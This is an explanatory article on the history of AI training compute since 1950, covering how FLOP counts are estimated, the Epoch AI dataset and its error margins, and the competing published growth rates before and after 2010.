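# Training compute and the growth of AI capabilities since 1950

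## What is training compute and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. The best-known chart of its history is by Charlie Giattino, Edouard Mathieu and Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022). Each circle is one AI system, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on the vertical axis. The earliest is Theseus, a robotic mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. It could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. PaLM, a Google language model whose training took 2.5 × 10^24 operations, was near the top right when the chart first appeared. The chart's main claim is its title, "As training computation has increased, AI systems have become more powerful".

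People draw three claims from this picture. The first is that training compute has grown exponentially since 1950, and faster after about 2010. The second is that the abilities of AI systems have risen along with it. The third is that the curve is regular enough to extend it and estimate when general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive. Roser's article covers all three within a few paragraphs, then describes a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who asked when training compute would match the computation of a human brain.

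The chart plots operations against dates, so neither axis measures ability. A reader who sees ability rising towards the top right is inferring it from what they already know about Theseus and PaLM. The growth of compute, its link with ability and the inference to a date are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. All three also depend on what the vertical axis counts and how reliable the numbers are.

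### Operations, parameters and data

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP. Some papers instead use the petaflop-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

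A modern AI model is in effect a very long formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. Veronika Samborska's *Scaling up* (Our World in Data, 2025) counts 40 parameters in Theseus, one for each wall it met, and 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training sets the parameters. During training, a language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and people use the model to answer questions, which is called inference.

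Compute is one of three inputs that determine how capable a trained system is, along with data and algorithms. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) studies compute because it is "the most readily quantified factor". Algorithmic ideas have no unit, so nobody can say how many separate Theseus from GPT-3. Data do have units, but a wall in a maze, a photograph and a token of text don't convert into one another, and a page of a textbook probably teaches a model more than a page of spam. Compute is easier to compare because multiplications can be counted the same way in a program that plays checkers and one that writes essays.

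The units are not quite uniform. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the data behind the chart, explains its conventions in *Estimation*. For some older systems, it counts operations on whole numbers because those were the ones that mattered. It also counts operations on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers equally, although 32-bit operations are more precise and usually take chips longer.

### Counting the operations

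If a developer has published a model's design and the amount of data it was trained on, anyone can work out the training compute. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an incoming number by a parameter and adding the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. So the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

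The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. For every layer of the network it has to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, since the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass through the layer, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Hence another 4N, and 6N in all. For a training run of D tokens the total is

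C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. By the same estimate, processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, which has no backward pass.

The rule leaves out the computation a transformer uses to compare each token with the others in its context. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this computation equals 2N multiplied by the context length and divided by twelve times the width of the model. For a model 1,600 numbers wide that processes 1,024 tokens at a time, it adds about 5%. It adds more when a model trains on very long documents. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should include only those, or the rule will overestimate compute.

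For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is short:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

which is also the figure that Epoch AI gives for the model.

### Multiplying chips by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the network at all:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, is the weakest part of the method. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, but reported values range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a later Google model.

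Epoch's worked example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had not published the utilisation or the number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company trained the model in 2020 and would have wanted the speed.

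The first transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, allows both calculations. Its large version trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens in total. It has about 2.1 × 10^8 parameters, but 6 × 10^7 of those are in look-up tables that turn words into numbers and do no arithmetic. That leaves 1.5 × 10^8, and 6ND gives 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP. (Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18.) The training run used eight Nvidia P100 chips for three and a half days. At their full speed of 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, they could have performed 2.3 × 10^19 operations, and assuming 30% utilisation gives 6.9 × 10^18. The close agreement is partly luck, because 40% would have been just as reasonable a guess and would have given an answer a third higher.

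When Epoch AI compared the two methods on a handful of models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can.

Many developers of large models now publish too little information for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute it knows, it fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, then finds the compute that would correspond to the undisclosed model's scores. This is sensible as a last resort, but it assumes the relationship between compute and ability that people want to use the data to establish. Epoch says analysts should exclude such estimates from any study of that relationship, and it labels them to make this possible.

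### Reading the growth rate

PaLM used more than five million times the training compute of AlexNet, the image classifier that held the record in 2012. On an ordinary axis with PaLM at the top, AlexNet and everything before it would lie flat along the bottom. The chart therefore uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. Each grid line marks 100 times the compute of the one below. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the line is steeper when growth is faster. Large errors are also hard to see, because a factor-of-two error moves a circle by only 15% of the gap between grid lines.

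Researchers describe the slope of such a line in three ways: as growth per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then

OOMs per year = log10(g)

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / log10(g) ≈ 3.61 / (OOMs per year)

Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020. Dividing 3.61 by the base-10 logarithm of 5, which is 0.70, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

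| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.15 | 24 months | 32× |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 1,000× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1 million× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 10 million× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10 billion× |

Rounding a growth rate matters because small differences compound. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for the period before 2010, alongside a doubling time of 21.3 months. A slope of exactly 0.2 would give a doubling time of 18 months, so the unrounded slope must be nearer 0.17. Over a decade, a slope of 0.2 implies 100-fold growth, while 0.17 implies about 50-fold.

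### The database and its errors

Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began the dataset by listing about a hundred important machine-learning papers and the resources behind each. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Sevilla said the work still involves a lot of guesswork and "a bit of detective work", because people rarely report the numbers plainly. The 2022 paper covered 123 systems. By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates, and by November 2026 it was tracking over 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Some of these models have no compute figure, so they can't appear on the chart.

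Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out which models count as "notable". A model must learn from data and must actually have been trained. It then qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results on a recognised benchmark, or historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than a million dollars (in 2023 money) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can admit other models at their discretion. The citation threshold was only 1,000 in earlier versions of the rules.

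Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their compute estimates to be right within a factor of about two. Epoch AI is now more cautious. It labels an estimate "confident" if the true value has a 90% probability of lying within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if the factor is 10, and "speculative" if it is 31. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and is labelled speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A factor of 31 gives a range from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That range probably overstates the uncertainty, because each model gets a single label for its compute, parameters and data, based on the least certain of the three. Even so, the ranges for undisclosed training runs are wide. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's main AI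 chip at the time) running for 90 to 165 days. The highest values give 4.6 times as many chip-days as the lowest, and uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further.

Errors of this kind have little effect on a trend over decades if they are random, because the compute figures span so many orders of magnitude that a factor of two in individual estimates hardly changes the slope. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their trend lines on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two. For the long periods, the growth rates stayed within fairly narrow bounds.

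Errors that change over time distort the measured growth rate, and secrecy, one source of error, has changed over time. Suppose compute grew 5× a year for four years, or 625-fold, and analysts got the starting point right but put the newest, least documented models at a third of their true compute. They would calculate growth of about 208-fold, or 3.8× a year. Unannounced models have a similar effect if they are among the largest.

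The choice of models can also affect the result. Only 215 of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026 date from before 2010. Most of those came from textbooks and reviews, so the early part of the chart reflects what these sources covered. The selection is broader for recent years, but the growth rate still varies with the models included. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1× a year for notable models from 2010 and 9.5× a year for notable language models from mid-2017, which started with less compute and were catching up. The estimates also cover only the final training run, because researchers seldom report the experiments that came before it.

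To reduce disputes about which small or obscure systems to include, Epoch AI tracks "frontier" models, which it defines as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. But this makes the trend depend on the largest models, and in recent years the companies that train those have often published the least about them. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked developers to report their compute routinely.

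## How fast did training compute grow between 1950 and 2010?

Training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, according to Sevilla and colleagues. That amounts to growth of nearly ten orders of magnitude. The estimate comes from a line fitted to 19 very different learning systems, and the meaning of "training" varied considerably among the early ones.

### From a mouse to a language model

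Shannon built Theseus at Bell Laboratories out of telephone relays, which are electrically operated switches. A motor-driven magnet under the floor moved the mouse around a maze of 25 squares. On the first run, the mouse moved by trial and error, and the relays stored the moves that worked. On the second run, it reached the cheese in 12 to 15 seconds without touching a wall, according to Time's *Mouse with a Memory*. If it started in an unexplored part of the maze, it returned to trial and error until it reached a familiar square.

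Epoch AI gives the training compute of Theseus as 40 FLOP, which is hardly a measurement. The 40 walls that Our World in Data counts as the mouse's parameters also serve as its data points, and the compute figure is the same number. The machine's relays only switched on and off, so it never added or multiplied decimal numbers. The idea that Theseus was about learning also came later. Sugimoto writes in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* that Bell Labs first regarded Shannon's maze machines as experiments for telephone switching equipment, especially its memory units. There is a case for including Theseus, since its behaviour did improve with experience, and MIT News calls it the first learning device of its kind. But storing one route through one maze is a training run only in a very loose sense, and the figure of 40 FLOP is best read as almost no compute.

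The fitted line starts in 1952, so Theseus does not affect the 21-month doubling time. It does make growth look faster on the chart, because a line from Theseus to the fitted value for 2010 would imply that compute doubled every 17 months.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a much clearer case. Samuel tried two ways of learning. In one, the program stored board positions along with its analysis of them, which let it look further ahead when they came up again. In the other, it kept adjusting the coefficients of the formula it used to score a position. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP, which equals ten hours at about 12,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of the IBM 704 that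 Samuel used. If Epoch AI calculated it this way, the figure covers everything the computer could have done in that time, including its search for moves.

The perceptron, by Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and ADALINE, by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford, were machines that learned to sort simple patterns into classes. Each multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. The perceptron changed its weights after a wrong answer, using electric motors to turn the dials that set them. In ADALINE, the size of the change depended on the size of the error, and the operator of an early version turned the knobs by hand. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP for the Mark I perceptron of 1957, 7.2 × 10^8 for a 1960 perceptron, and 6.6 × 10^3 for ADALINE, which came three months later. The 1960 perceptron and ADALINE were fairly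 similar machines, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000.

Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980) was a layered network for recognising shapes wherever they appeared in an image. It learned from repeated exposure to unlabelled shapes. Its training took an estimated 2.7 × 10^8 FLOP, less than Samuel's program had used two decades earlier.

NETtalk (1987), by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to pronounce English text. The researchers gave it text along with the correct sounds and adjusted its weights using a backward pass of the kind used today. Training took an estimated 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM presented TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, giving it an unlimited supply of examples. After each move it shifted its earlier estimate of who would win towards its newer one. Its training took 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP.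 LeNet-5, a 1998 network from AT&T that read handwritten characters, took 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP to train, less than a sixth as much as TD-Gammon.

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that predicted the next word from the few words before it, a task close to GPT-3's. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP on the Brown corpus, a standard sample of American English, and 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP on Associated Press news.

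### The fitted trend

The trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues rises from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010, or about 33 doublings. They give a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 29 months for the doubling time. Their abstract rounds the central estimate to 20 months, while their conclusion gives 18. A system's date accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of its compute.

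The remaining 23% is large in practice because the scale is logarithmic. The table compares Epoch AI's current estimates with a line that starts at 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 and doubles every 21.3 months.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 6.9 × 10^5 | 3 times above |
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 800 times above |
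| ADALINE | 1960 | 6.6 × 10^3 | 130 times below |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 7 times below |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10^10 | on the line |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 90 times above |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10^12 | on the line |
| Neural language model (AP News) | 2003 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 120 times above |

The estimated growth rate is fairly stable across samples. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 19.6 months when they extended the period to 2011, which added seven systems. They found 19.9 months using only the ten systems that set a record for compute, though they warn that outliers tend to dominate trends in records.

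In 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues had reached a similar answer in an addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which had covered systems from 2012 onwards. They used ten older papers, starting with the perceptron, and found that training compute doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Many of the papers left out details of the computers involved, so Sastry and colleagues aimed only for estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not independent, because Sevilla and colleagues drew on earlier datasets and used OpenAI's estimation methods.

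### Moore's law and research budgets

Both teams compared their result with Moore's law. This is the observation, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It isn't a law of physics, and it concerns transistors, not calculations. But the number of operations per second that a dollar buys has grown at roughly the same pace, and this is what matters for training:

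training compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar

Training compute grew at about the same rate as operations per dollar. This suggests that researchers in 2010 spent about as much on a training run as researchers did in the 1950s, but got more computation for their money.

If compute per dollar doubled every two years for 58 years, it doubled 29 times and grew by a factor of about 500 million. Training compute on the fitted line grew by a factor of nearly 7 billion. Spending per run would then have risen about 12-fold, or 4 to 5% a year, and some of that could be inflation. That rise is small enough to call spending roughly flat compared with the growth in compute per dollar.

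However, the confidence interval is consistent with very different histories. With a doubling time of 17 months, compute would have grown 2 trillion-fold and spending per run almost 4,000-fold. With a doubling time of 29 months, compute would have grown about 14 million-fold, and spending per run would have fallen to less than a thirtieth of its starting level. The data are therefore compatible with flat budgets but are only weak evidence for them. Neither team collected data on the cost of the early experiments. Sastry and colleagues suggested that the trend reflected both researchers' willingness to spend and limits on how much compute they could use at the time, but said it was hard to draw a strong conclusion.

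### How steady was the growth?

The 19 systems span 58 years, an average of one every three years. They are enough to show that compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and much more slowly than it did later, but too few to show that the growth was steady. Epoch AI's longer list gives some reason to think it wasn't.

On that list, no system between the 1960 perceptron and NETtalk in 1987 used more compute than the perceptron's 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP. The closest was a network from October 1986, in a paper that helped to popularise back-propagation, at 6.7 × 10^8. The record stood for 27 years, during which Moore's law would imply a roughly 10,000-fold improvement in hardware. Between the 1986 network and the larger of Bengio's two runs, in 2003, compute rose about 2.5 million-fold, doubling roughly every nine months. The average doubling time from the 1960 perceptron to the 2003 run is 24 months,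 which matches Moore's law, although compute did not grow at that pace in either part of the period.

Comparing a few record-holders exaggerates the contrast, and the flat stretch may partly come from missing data. The list's only compute estimate for 1967 to 1979 is for Fukushima's Cognitron, a forerunner of the Neocognitron, so a larger run from those years may have gone unrecorded. Budgets may also have fallen. Samuel had hours on one of the most powerful computers of the 1950s, while few people working on neural networks around 1980 had anything comparable for their time.

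Sastry and colleagues wrote that the "AI winters", the periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, seemed to have had only "a small effect" on training compute. Their data can't settle this for the winter of the 1970s, because their chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk. The evidence is better for the winter that began in the late 1980s, and it supports their claim. The record for training compute rose at least 600-fold between NETtalk in 1987 and TD-Gammon in 1992.

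One reason the second AI winter does not stand out in a chart of training compute may be that most of the money lost had gone into expert systems, which drew much of the AI investment of the 1980s. These programs applied rules that programmers wrote down after interviewing specialists such as doctors or engineers. They did not learn from data, so they used no training compute, and OpenAI left them out for this reason.

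### What the record leaves out

The chart also omits the best-known AI system of the 1990s, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Epoch AI's list includes Deep Blue but gives no figure for its training compute. Deep Blue used a great deal of computation, but nearly all of it during games, when it searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with a formula its designers had largely worked out by hand. The chart is therefore not a complete history of AI up to 2010.

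Other systems did learn but have no compute estimate. About half of the roughly 120 pre-2010 entries on the list lack one. These include support vector machines, which were among the most popular learning methods of the 1990s and 2000s, and several leading entries in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Operations are easiest to count in neural networks, so the early trend mostly reflects neural networks, which were a minority interest for much of the period.

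Relying on textbooks and reviews also favours famous work, and an obscure paper from 1965 is harder to find than one from 2005. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to add more small experiments from recent years than from earlier ones, which would make the early doubling time slightly longer.

Some additions since 2022 have the opposite effect. Epoch AI now lists SB-LM, a 2007 language model that estimated the probability of each word by counting word sequences in a huge collection of text. Its training ran on 1,500 processors and took about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly 18,000 times the fitted line's value for that year and three times the compute of AlexNet, which was thought to have set the record in 2012.

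## How fast has training compute grown since 2010?

The largest known training run of 2026 used about two billion times as much compute as AlexNet did in 2012. That is growth of 4.6× a year for 14 years, or a doubling every 5.4 months, about four times as fast as before 2010. Published doubling times for shorter periods range from 3.4 months to more than two years, and a single Go-playing program accounts for much of that gap.

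### The largest training runs

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto, 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | Published details |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind, October 2017 | about 1.4 × 10^23 | OpenAI's estimate of 300,000 times AlexNet |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Published details |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published details |
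| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Inferred from reports of hardware and training time |
| Gemini Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Inferred from partial hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Inferred by scaling up an estimate for Grok 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Inferred; a New York Times count that draws on Epoch AI |

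AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and every later model in the table is a language model. Compute grew unevenly from row to row. It only about doubled in the two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but rose eightfold in the 11 months between PaLM and GPT-4.

The figures towards the bottom are less certain. Google published PaLM's size (540 billion parameters) and its training data (780 billion tokens), so anyone can check its compute with the 6ND rule. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI had to rely partly on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them and gave no figure for eight.

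Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, based on what Epoch knew about Grok 3 and on xAI's often vague statements about how much larger the new run was. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so that many hours at full speed would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%. Either xAI ran its chips unusually efficiently, or it used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or the estimate is somewhat high.

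The estimates for GPT-4.5 are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's list of large models gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's total. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts its training cost at around $500 million, only slightly below Grok 4's. That much money would normally buy several times more compute than the list gives for GPT-4.5.

The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from an October 2026 New York Times article, *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*. Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026) reports that the newspaper counted "nearly an octillion" calculations (an octillion is 10^27) and based its numbers on Epoch AI's estimates. The count is therefore not an independent check on those estimates.

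A total of 10^27 operations is at least consistent with what OpenAI has disclosed about the hardware. The company described the run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer identifies them as Nvidia chips. If they were from the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's generation, each would peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations, a plausible length for a large run.

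### Why the published growth rates differ

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first widely quoted estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute*. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown 11.5× a year. The original version gave 3.5 months, which is the figure in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They used 15 systems whose results were fairly well known, which had used a lot of compute for their time, and which came with enough information for an estimate. The growth rate depends almost entirely on the two ends of the series. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18 doublings in about five years.

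Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that training GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero. That put the doubling time since 2018 at more than two years.

OpenAI's period ends with AlphaGo Zero, which Lyzhov uses as the baseline for comparison. AlphaGo Zero used so much compute for 2017 that it makes growth look faster before that date and slower after it. Measuring directly from AlexNet to GPT-3 gives a doubling time of 4.8 months.

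Later growth matched neither rate. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10^32 FLOP by September 2026, roughly 400,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If compute had doubled every two years after GPT-3, the largest run would have used only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1/300 of that estimate.

Sevilla and colleagues had a different explanation for the conflict. They divided the models released since 2010 into two groups. Most followed what they called the regular-scale trend, with compute doubling every 5.7 months. In late 2015 a separate group of large-scale models appeared, starting with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. These used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the regular trend, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months. Large companies had trained them, presumably with budgets that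 other researchers lacked. Counting the slow growth before 2010, this makes three eras, which they named Pre Deep Learning, Deep Learning and Large-Scale. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.)

On this account, OpenAI's series began with regular models and ended with large-scale ones, so a single trend line through it made the jump between the two groups look like steady growth. Lyzhov compared two large-scale models, and training compute in that group was growing more slowly.

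The scheme explains both results, but the large-scale group is weak evidence for a third era. Sevilla and colleagues first chose its members by intuition, then found a statistical cut-off that matched their choice. The 9.9-month figure is based on 16 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. They acknowledged that the slower growth might be noise and that they were not confident in the distinction between the groups.

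Another problem is that the two fitted lines converge. The large-scale line starts about 1,300 times above the regular one in late 2015 but is only about 30 times above it by 2022. If both trends had continued, the lines would have crossed around 2027, after which "large-scale" models would have used less compute than regular ones. The same pattern would appear if a few companies jumped ahead and the rest of the field then caught up.

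### Growth at the frontier

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It replaced the large-scale group with its top-10 definition of the frontier, which is simpler and depends less on outliers. The same data show growth of 3.7× a year from 2010 to May 2024 under the old definition and 5.3× under the new one, a difference that compounds to a factor of 36 over ten years. The exact cut-off matters much less, because any choice between the top 5 and the top 20 gives between 5.1× and 5.5×.

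A constant growth rate doesn't fit the frontier well, however. Epoch AI compared a straight line on the logarithmic chart with a line that bends once, scoring each on closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. It repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and the bent line scored better every time. The best date for the bend was January 2018, though anything from October 2016 to August 2019 was plausible. After the bend, frontier compute grew 4.2× a year (90% confidence interval: 3.6× to 4.9×), compared with an average of 6.9× a year from 2010 to June 2020.

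These post-2018 figures exclude AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual in machine learning. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3× a year. Excluding them but allowing the trend line to jump as well as change slope raises it to 4.8×. Growth slows in both cases, but how much it slows depends on these judgment calls. The case for exclusion has weakened, since developers now spend more of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which language models generate their own attempts at tasks.

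Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the bend. Before 2018, researchers used much less compute than was available, so they could expand quickly on small but growing clusters of chips. For training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

Growth in training compute slowed later for language models. Compute for the ten largest rose steeply until about mid-2020, when GPT-3 brought language models level with the largest AI models of any kind. From then until May 2024 it grew about 5× a year, with a wide interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. The 9.5× annual growth rate for notable language models since 2017 therefore includes a one-time catch-up.

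OpenAI's GPT series shows how large that effect can be. In the New York Times figures that Parekh reports, training compute rose from 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, an increase of about 50 million times, or 9× a year. But the series started from a low level, since GPT-1 used only about one eight-thousandth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero had used eight months earlier. Epoch AI found that compute for each company's top models up to May 2024 grew 5.3× a year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta, though all three estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

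The most recent published estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), is that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. The dashboard also reports that compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold in that time. At 5× a year, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, so one that began in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025. The data behind the 5× rate may therefore not include GPT-6 Astra.

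| Analysis | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov (2021) | Largest models, 2018–2020 | under 1.4× | over 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
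| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Frontier models, 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Frontier models, 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The two extreme results come from small samples over short periods. The larger datasets mostly show growth of between 4× and 5.3× a year, and in 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarizing the rate as 4–5×. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these analyses use successive versions of the same database.

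### Predicting later models from GPT-3

Epoch AI also tested its growth rates by retrodiction, checking whether they could have predicted the largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3, the largest model at the beginning of the decade, and extended its compute at 4× and 5× a year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table adds one slower and one faster rate, and extends all four to GPT-6 Astra.

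| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× a year | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 4× a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^27 |
| 6.9× a year | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Estimated compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | nearly 10^27 |

The 4× and 5× rates closely bracket both 2023 models, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but this is a weak test because Epoch AI derived those rates from data that included both models. Using only the models a forecaster would have had in June 2020, Epoch AI calculated growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. These rates give a range for GPT-4 that spans a factor of about nine and, as Epoch AI points out, contains the estimate of its compute. But someone predicting the largest models would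 naturally have used the frontier rate, and would have overshot by a factor of about three for GPT-4 and six for Gemini Ultra.

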